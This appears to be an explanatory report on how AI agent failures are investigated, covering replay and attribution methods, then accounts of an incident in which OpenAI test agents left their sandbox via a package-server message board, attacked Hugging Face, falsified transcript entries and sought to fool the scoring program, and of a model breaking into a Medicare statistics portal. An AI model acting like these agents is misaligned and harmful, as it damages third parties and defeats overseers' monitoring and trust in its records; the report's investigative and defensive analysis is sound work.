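Twenty runs per group are enough only because the difference is so large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed in each group is roughly:

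*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If a new warning in the instructions reduced wrong refunds from 85% to 70%, the shop would need about 118 runs per group to detect the reduction. Detecting a reduction half as large, to 77.5%, would take about 420 runs per group.

### Causal Agent Replay

The shop could choose what to change because it already suspected the lookup. Causal Agent Replay, which Shah published in June 2026, can also search for the step responsible. It can change a run in five ways: by having the model decide again at a step, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the context, or switching to a different model from that step on. To search, it goes through the steps in turn. At each one it keeps all earlier actions as recorded, has the model decide again and lets the run continue many times.

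When a run is repeated from step 1, the model also makes new decisions at every later step. If the real mistake was at step 5, the rerun gives the model another chance to avoid it, so step 1 appears to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome.

This search would be of limited use for the €4,500 refund. If the model decides again after reading "4500", it still requests the wrong amount in about 17 of 20 runs. The search might identify the payment request as the point of commitment, but it would not show that a different lookup result almost always prevents the error. To discover that, the shop has to replace the tool result.

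Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model decides again. With both recorded mistakes in place, the run always fails. With new decisions at both steps, it fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the two steps together account for 91 percentage points of the failure rate. But the search would attribute all 91 points to step 1, because a new decision there also leads to a new one at step 2. It would attribute another 70 points to step 2, because a new decision at step 2 alone reduces the failure rate from 100% to 30%. The total is 161 points, which is 70 more than the two steps' combined effect.

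Shah's tool can instead divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It puts the recorded mistakes back one at a time, in different orders, and averages how much each one adds to the failure rate:

- If step 1 comes first, it raises the rate from 9% to 30%, which is 21 points.
- If it comes second, it raises the rate from 30% to 100%, which is 70 points.

The average is 45.5 points. Step 2 gets the same, and the two add up to 91.

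Shah tested the method on an artificial model whose true total was 0.91, as in this example. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. In another artificial model, with three steps, the search correctly identified the middle step as decisive. These results show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but not how well the tool performs on a real agent.

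Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that Shah gives no figure for the tool's action-match rate, the share of actions that are the same in a replay. Shah demonstrates the tool with simulated tools, and it does not handle real ones with side effects. Computing Shapley values can also take a great many reruns, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps.

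### Does a repair do better than running the agent again?

One successful rerun after a developer changes the agent doesn't prove that the change fixed the problem. In the invented counts, 3 of the 20 unchanged reruns gave the correct refund, so a useless fix would pass a single test about 15% of the time.

Luan and colleagues compared several repair methods on their 536 failed web tasks. Some restarted the task from the beginning and had up to three attempts. Others replayed the run up to a chosen step and intervened once.

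| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Ask the agents to reflect on their failed answer, then start again | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Give the agents advice from a separate critic, then start again | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a step with symptoms of failure | 1 | 20.15% |

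Reflection and criticism did no better than running the agents again. The successful method used fixed rules and a language model to look for symptoms such as a violated instruction, a repeated action or an unresolved error. It then gave the agents an instruction that addressed the symptom. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the instruction. They also didn't let the agents continue from the same steps without an instruction, so chance may explain some of the 20.15%. Chance probably explains only a small part, because the rate for random steps was low.

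Successful runs were unstable too. When the researchers repeated 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. In another case, a rerun passed the benchmark's test without fixing the original problem. The agents had been asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and had failed to extract the weather data. In the rerun they still had no data, but they answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the answer happened to be correct.

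### Finding the step by reading the log

If a run has 40 model calls, testing every step with 20 continuations from each call would take 16,400 model calls, even without control runs. Investigators therefore usually begin by reading the log, or having a language model read it, to narrow down which steps to test.

Researchers test such readers on failed runs in which people have labelled the faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of failures for which the reader names the labelled step. Agent accuracy, which applies to systems where several agents work together, is the share for which the reader names the right agent, even if it names the wrong step.

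*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known benchmark. It found that language models were better at identifying the agent responsible when they read the whole log at once, but better at identifying the step responsible when they read it piece by piece. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared the original step accuracies with the best published since, and with those of simple rules that ignore the log's content.

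| Type of system in Who&When | Original result, 2025 | Best published, 2026 | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents assembled by software | 25.5% | 52% | 16% (always name the first step) |
| Teams of agents designed by people | 8.8% | 28% | 12% (always name the last step) |

Progress has been considerable, but even the best readers miss the labelled step in about half of the easier cases and most of the harder ones. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a small specialised system was better than large language models at naming the step on Who&When, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. The system's scoring uses each step's position in the run, so some of its advantage may come from where the labelled steps tend to fall.

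Naagarajan and Streif found that the position of the labels can greatly affect how accurate a method appears. On three sets of failures by customer service agents, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label went to the point where they stopped. Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a decisive step, the first database change after which the correct result could no longer be reached. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. When they scored only failures with such a step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

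Even a step confirmed by replay may not be the one an investigator needs. By this definition, the decisive step in the €4,500 refund is the payment, because the correct refund was still possible after the lookup. But the shop's reruns show that changing the lookup result also prevents the error.

TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, identifies all the errors in a run rather than just one, according to *DCFA* (2026), which presents a method for finding the decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked error in 81.1% of its 143 runs, with an average of about four. People also disagree about which step to blame. In Luan and colleagues' study, three trained annotators all chose the same step in 74% of failures.

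Canale and Soulis test each diagnosis by rerunning the agent, without using labels. They gave 13 language models the full record of each of their 62 failures, told them that the run had failed, and asked for one step and one replacement action. They then restored the run, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They subtracted the success rate with the agent's own action from the success rate with the replacement.

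Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. One model, asked to diagnose each run a second time, chose the same step only 74% of the time.

Choosing the same step as others was also a different skill from repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them. In one run, most models chose step 43, and their corrections mostly raised the number of successes from one in five to five in five. Another model chose step 42, and its correction reduced the number of successes from three in five to none. A correction based on a plausible diagnosis can therefore make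 things worse, and the shop would discover this only by testing it.

A successful repair does not necessarily show where a failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment would count as a repair. Their study covers only one simulated environment, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

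### Full and partial traces

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing parts of a log makes failures harder to diagnose. The study used 220 failed runs from three agent systems, recorded by software that intercepted every request to the model, every response and the tool calls that followed. Experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. A language model that could search the log then tried to identify both, with different parts of the record missing.

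| What the reader received | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, the agents or the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The missing information probably caused the 13-point decline in step accuracy, since the runs and labels stayed the same. With 220 failures, the decline is more than three standard errors. A simpler reader that received the whole log at once showed a similar decline, from 28% to 16%. The inputs matter because the order of the outputs does not show what information each agent had when it acted. The researchers also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, which contains only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them.

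The experiment probably understates the harm from default tracing. Even its least detailed record included the text of every output, whereas OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out both inputs and outputs unless someone chooses to record them. The experiment did not test diagnosing failures from names, timings and token counts alone.

However, even with full records and the correct answer to the task, the readers identified the labelled step in only 30% of cases. Without the answer, their accuracy was 26%. Letting the reader rerun parts of the run to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct identifications out of 220 failures. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. A stronger reader might make better use of a full record, but it could not recover a tool result missing from the log.

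### Joint causes, edited contexts and missing models

The question of which single step caused a failure often has no good answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps in one run may each pass the counterfactual test. Two causes can also hide each other's effects. If the customer's message had also mentioned a price of €4,500, correcting only the lookup or only the message might have changed nothing, and the shop would have to change both in the same rerun.

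A lenient test can identify too many steps as causes. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of succeeding on any rerun, as in the refund example. Five replacements that have no effect would produce at least one success 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵). Comparing the success rate after replacement with the rate in unchanged reruns prevents this mistake.

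An edited context may also describe a situation that could never arise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against correcting the history while leaving the outside world as the error left it. If the shop changes the lookup result to "45.00 EUR" but `get_order` still returns "4500", an agent that checks the order again will find a contradiction, and its reaction will show little about the original incident. The shop should therefore also change the test copy of the order database.

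An edit can also change more than the investigator intends. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a model's own wrong statement and presented the same text as coming from a user, a tool or memory. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the statement by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who moves a sentence from a tool result into the user's message is therefore testing the effect of the source as well as the content. One precaution is to run another control group with an irrelevant edit of the same length in the same place.

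The restored run may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed randomly 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. As in Liu and Lu's study, the saved state lacked the random number generator's position, and all the copies matched the original once the researchers saved that too. A comparison between changed and unchanged copies can still be fair when both lack the same hidden state, but it may apply to a slightly different situation from the incident.

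The most serious practical obstacle is that the provider may have retired the original model, so the shop can rerun the incident only with a successor. If the successor also overpays in most runs with "4500" and in none with "45.00 EUR", the missing unit becomes a more likely explanation for the original error, though a different model might fail for a different reason. If the successor never overpays, the shop learns that its current agent handles this order safely, but it still doesn't know why the old one overpaid.

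## What did the investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion recover and miss?

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and found a route through it to the internet. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on its production servers, collected credentials and copied private code. Hugging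 Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, and announced this the next day.

Three groups of investigators have published accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first, then a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes what they could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices.

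| Investigators | Main records | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own security telemetry and about 17,600 of the agents' actions | The agents' reasoning text and, until 20 July, any knowledge of who ran them |
| OpenAI | Alerts, server records, transcripts, training history | Until 20 July, any knowledge that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Wijk and colleagues | 1.2 million message-board entries, about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Exact times of actions, direct access to server data, the main model, the training history |

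### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI's monitoring raised three alerts before the company discovered what its agents had done.

| Date | What set off the alert | What responders concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports inside the research environment | ExploitGym agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems | The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
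| 5 July | The package server had gone down the night before under heavy traffic from agents | The server had an unauthorised user and plugins that could run commands, so someone had gained administrator-level control | Took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a new server |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls by accounts connected with the package server | The activity came from an ExploitGym run, with no sign yet of a connection to Hugging Face | Began to stop the runs within six hours |

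An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders on 27 June worked out which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating. Yet OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware in early July of the message board and of how much the communication mattered. More telemetry would not have helped here, because the important finding existed but did not reach the people who decided what to do next. They treated the incident on 5 July as a compromised server, closed the vulnerability and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The following day, agents were leaving messages on the new server.

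OpenAI has since expanded a system that reads agents' reasoning text and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI claims that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope.

The claim is plausible, because the first message on the main board came about 54 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, which makes this incident an easy test for it, and OpenAI gives no rate of false alarms. An alert also doesn't stop an activity by itself. The alert on 27 June reached on-call staff, who let the test continue. An earlier alert might have made less difference than OpenAI's new rule, under which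 staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### How the two companies discovered they had the same incident

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents had carried out the intrusion.

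An outside storage account connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion. While following up the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been keeping files in an account on another company's platform, and preserved copies. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

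Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others that both companies had the same attacker. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where any attacker could have found them. If the two matching credentials were among those 14, they would be weak evidence. Others could also have used the storage account, because its password had leaked. The hostname is much stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use OpenAI's internal server.

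No trace identifier connected the companies' records, so investigators had to compare the text in them, which was possible only because both companies had kept it. If OpenAI's responders had deleted the files in the storage account without copying them first, investigators might have taken much longer to discover the connection.

### Actions without reasoning text

Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. The sandbox belonged to a third party, and the agents had taken it over and run part of the attack from it. Hugging Face was lucky to have these logs, because attackers do not normally leave the victim a record of their commands. The total is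 a minimum, since it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Day in July | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

The count fell by half between 11 and 12 July. Wijk and colleagues, working from different records, found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. These included all 11 that their AI tools had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they did not examine the ends of those transcripts and do not know why it happened. OpenAI's report does not explain it either. The attack may therefore have lost most of its force by accident, more than a day before Hugging Face locked the agents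 out.

An action log can show in great detail what an attacker did without identifying the attacker. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions. Neither was correct, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards itself to measure what its models could do. Hugging Face also called the attacker "the agent" in its timeline, but the transcripts at OpenAI came from about 700 separate runs.

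The investigators also disagree about motive. Hugging Face believed that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how ExploitGym's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. An AI tool examined the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

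Hugging Face's explanation was a reasonable guess from the actions alone, because an agent that copies a private dataset of test material looks the same whatever its motive. The reasoning text makes the other explanation more likely but does not prove it. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to tell apart.

### The first 285 transcripts

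Wijk and colleagues began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more, and by the end of that visit they had about 285 transcripts and a full copy of the board. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or the vulnerabilities the agents exploited.

This way of finding the relevant runs missed most of them. To test the set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Tracing misses some authors, so the true share was probably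 a little higher.

The sample was large enough to reveal the problem but too small to estimate its extent precisely. With 3 of 15 messages traced, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 7% to 45%. With 25% of 300 messages traced, it runs from about 20% to 30%.

Wijk and colleagues could not follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it, because too much was missing. After their second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They could not tell whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. They also took "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, for a stage in a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others.

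A search for signs of intrusion is also unsuited to measuring how common the behaviour was, because it looks for agents that took part. It cannot show what share of agents declined, and it may miss agents that only built tools or assigned tasks.

For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI ran a simpler search for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned both the board's location and the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. It found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier set, that made about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues could now calculate that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack.

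The two searches found partly different runs. By subtraction, roughly 100 of the 285 transcripts in the first set were missing from the second, even though they contained signs of intrusion. The 90% figure also applies only to agents on the board, and most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined it.

### How complete was the final set?

Wijk and colleagues repeated their test on the larger set with a new random sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote the message. They believe that another six came from agents in the set, although they could not find the action. Only one message had no identifiable author. (Their table lists seven messages in the middle group, which would make 101. One message, sent by a background script after its agent's transcript had ended, may fit two of the categories.)

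They conclude that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain slightly over 90% of it. Both conclusions are reasonable given the sample, though the first is slightly too strong. If 99 of 100 messages have a known author, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. For 93 of 100, it runs from 86% to 97%.

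The board gave the investigators an independent count. But every message in the sample came from the board, so the test can't detect agents that attacked Hugging Face without posting there, or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package server. Wijk and colleagues consider this estimate consistent with their own findings but did not examine it closely. They also found agents sharing files through outside services.

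Resets caused some of the gaps in the transcripts. An agent's environment occasionally returned to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it but left the agent's messages on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had lost the record of writing them. It remarked in its reasoning text that it didn't remember sending them. Using a separate method, Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Other transcripts seem to end too early, for reasons nobody has established.

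The record has a larger gap before 7 July. When OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July, the new one started empty, and Wijk and colleagues saw no board activity from the ten days before that. The only transcript they received from that period came from the first agent believed to have gained administrator control of the server. For the rest, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist.

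### Transcripts without times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could tell which agent made a discovery first or which agents were copying others.

Wijk and colleagues estimated when each action happened from the few times recorded in the transcript. These appear by chance, for instance when the agent runs a command that prints the date or receives a web page with a fresh timestamp. The researchers spread the other actions evenly between these known times. If the 100th entry dates from 10:00 and the 140th from 10:20, the method puts the 110th at 10:05. But if the 101st entry was a command that took 15 minutes, the 110th actually happened at about 10:16.

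To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The investigators note that these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten known times among them were correct to within seconds, and the ten estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

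That is accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, and the main events agree with OpenAI's own list.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues (UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server discloses internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

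The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI's report drew in part on their investigation.

OpenAI dates the first message on the new server to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say that an agent established the main board at about 23:00. They add that this agent had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries there, and had made some as a test. The two times probably differ because OpenAI counted the first entry, while Wijk and colleagues counted the first one meant for other agents to read.

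The estimated times are not accurate enough to answer finer questions, such as which agent first falsified its transcript. Three agents appear to have falsified entries in their transcripts shortly before the agent whose method became popular. Wijk and colleagues can't tell whether these three failed to publicise their methods or whether the estimated times are wrong. Their analysis also dated another falsified entry to before the message board existed, which they believe is a mistake.

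### Falsified entries

The agents believed that a program would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief led the agents to put a great deal of effort into falsifying the transcripts, and some succeeded. In one test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

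Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. The cases they found were all small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, and they argue that agents capable of it would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. The argument is fair, but some falsification may have been good enough to leave no sign in the transcript.

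The agents gave themselves away by openly discussing their experiments in their reasoning text, which they did not try to alter. They apparently assumed that the scoring program would not read it. Investigators can't count on this in other incidents, because models' reasoning text often omits things that influenced them. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were false from the moment the software wrote them. A separate record of the commands that ran might have exposed the false entries, but Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's server data.

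Agents also tried to tamper with the message board, which was a separate record. Wijk and colleagues saw attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that the agents changed the board much, but they can't rule it out. Agents gained administrator control of the package server on 13 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether the agents altered logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents altered the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI did not count the small experiments. But Wijk and colleagues guess that a program checking the agents' work would have read transcripts like the ones they received. They could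 not respond to OpenAI's report in their own because they did not see it before it came out. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with what its monitors received. The answer matters because OpenAI is relying more heavily on such monitors.

### AI readers of the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing over six days. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

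The AI readers often made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. None of those agents alerted anyone. The first search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls. A later search designed to find them still missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board, so the count of 96 is probably too low.

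Mistakes like these most affect claims that a behaviour was rare, because people can check what an AI reader found, such as a quotation or a falsified command, but not what the readers missed. Wijk and colleagues report that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from humans, but this finding depends on AI readers that had already overlooked one form of concealment.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it to look harmless. The reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second reader review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

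Another reason for caution is that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the investigators used to read the evidence. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Having a second company's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

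Hugging Face also used AI to read the logs, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained many real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem until OpenAI turned off the safeguards for them.

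### What only OpenAI could examine

The research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, but Wijk and colleagues could not run it. OpenAI had stopped using it on 25 July, four days before they arrived, and says it deactivated and encrypted the model. This was a sensible precaution after the intrusion, but it ruled out counterfactual reruns. Outsiders could therefore report the reasons that agents wrote down but not test them.

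OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, and both sides agreed on seven questions. The agreement left out questions from METR's general framework about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published text, and it limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 verbatim excerpts from the reasoning text, compared with more than 100 in their private report. They state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the omissions they mark.

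The three investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work. They acknowledge that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can give the most weight to findings reported with numbers and methods, such as the coverage estimate, because OpenAI had less opportunity to shape them.

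The evidence about causes in training comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI searched the reasoning text from past training runs and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common but became more serious. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. These findings fit OpenAI's explanation that training reinforced the habits behind the attack. Only an ablation, which METR suggests for thorough investigations, could show how much of the behaviour would have remained without the tasks that rewarded it.

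OpenAI could also compare the agents on the board with all the others. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This strongly suggests that agents joined the board because they couldn't solve their tasks, but OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the longer they were allowed to work. Since agents may spend longer on tasks they can't solve, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

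After the incident, OpenAI ran an experiment that comes closest to a counterfactual test. It gave models ExploitGym tasks and measured how often they tried to compromise systems outside the task. With the harness and standing instructions from one of its products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research set-up. (The report refers to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another.) If the result holds up, the set-up mattered a great deal. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested, so the result may not apply to the research model. OpenAI also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

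## Who must keep the records, for how long, and who may read them?

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could read only what OpenAI gave them. An investigator of the €4,500 refund would also depend on other organisations, because no organisation has the whole record.

| Who holds the record | What it holds about the refund | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Its copy of each prompt and response, the raw reasoning text, and details of the servers and software that produced the response | What the tools did |
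| The shop, as deployer | The harness log, tool arguments and results, approvals, the agent's memory, and a summary of the reasoning | Raw reasoning text, and conditions on the provider's servers |
| The supplier, the payment company and the bank | What "4500" meant, and whether the money moved | Why the agent asked for it |

The raw reasoning text is the hardest of these records for a deployer to obtain, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally return only a summary and an encrypted version. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason when it first hid the raw text in 2024.

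The shop should store the encrypted version even though it can't read it, because the provider may have deleted its own copy. Only the provider has the key, so the shop should settle in its contract whether the provider will decrypt the shop's copy after an incident.

### How long providers keep prompts and responses

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of its API (the interface that deployers' software uses) for up to 30 days to detect abuse. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in an IntuitionLabs guide for life-science companies, these logs contain prompts, responses and metadata such as classifier outputs. OpenAI may keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people from harm. In mid-2025, the usual period was also 30 days for Anthropic's API, but 55 days for Google's Gemini API.

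Customers with sensitive data can ask for stricter terms. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves customers' content out of its abuse logs. Under Zero Data Retention, it also stores no content for features such as saved conversations, as long as the customer uses parts of the API that qualify. Approved customers can choose a setting for each project, so two agents at the same company may have different rules. An investigator has to find out which setting applied to the agent on the day of the incident.

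If the shop's accountant discovers the bad refund after 40 days, the provider will normally have deleted its copy of the prompts and responses. The shop still has its own log but can't check it against the provider's copy. With zero retention, the provider would never have kept a copy.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model on research questions, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, reports that the model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no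 evidence that the model read anyone's medical records.

The timeline below comes from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The article is based on emails and messages tabled in parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs the portal.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
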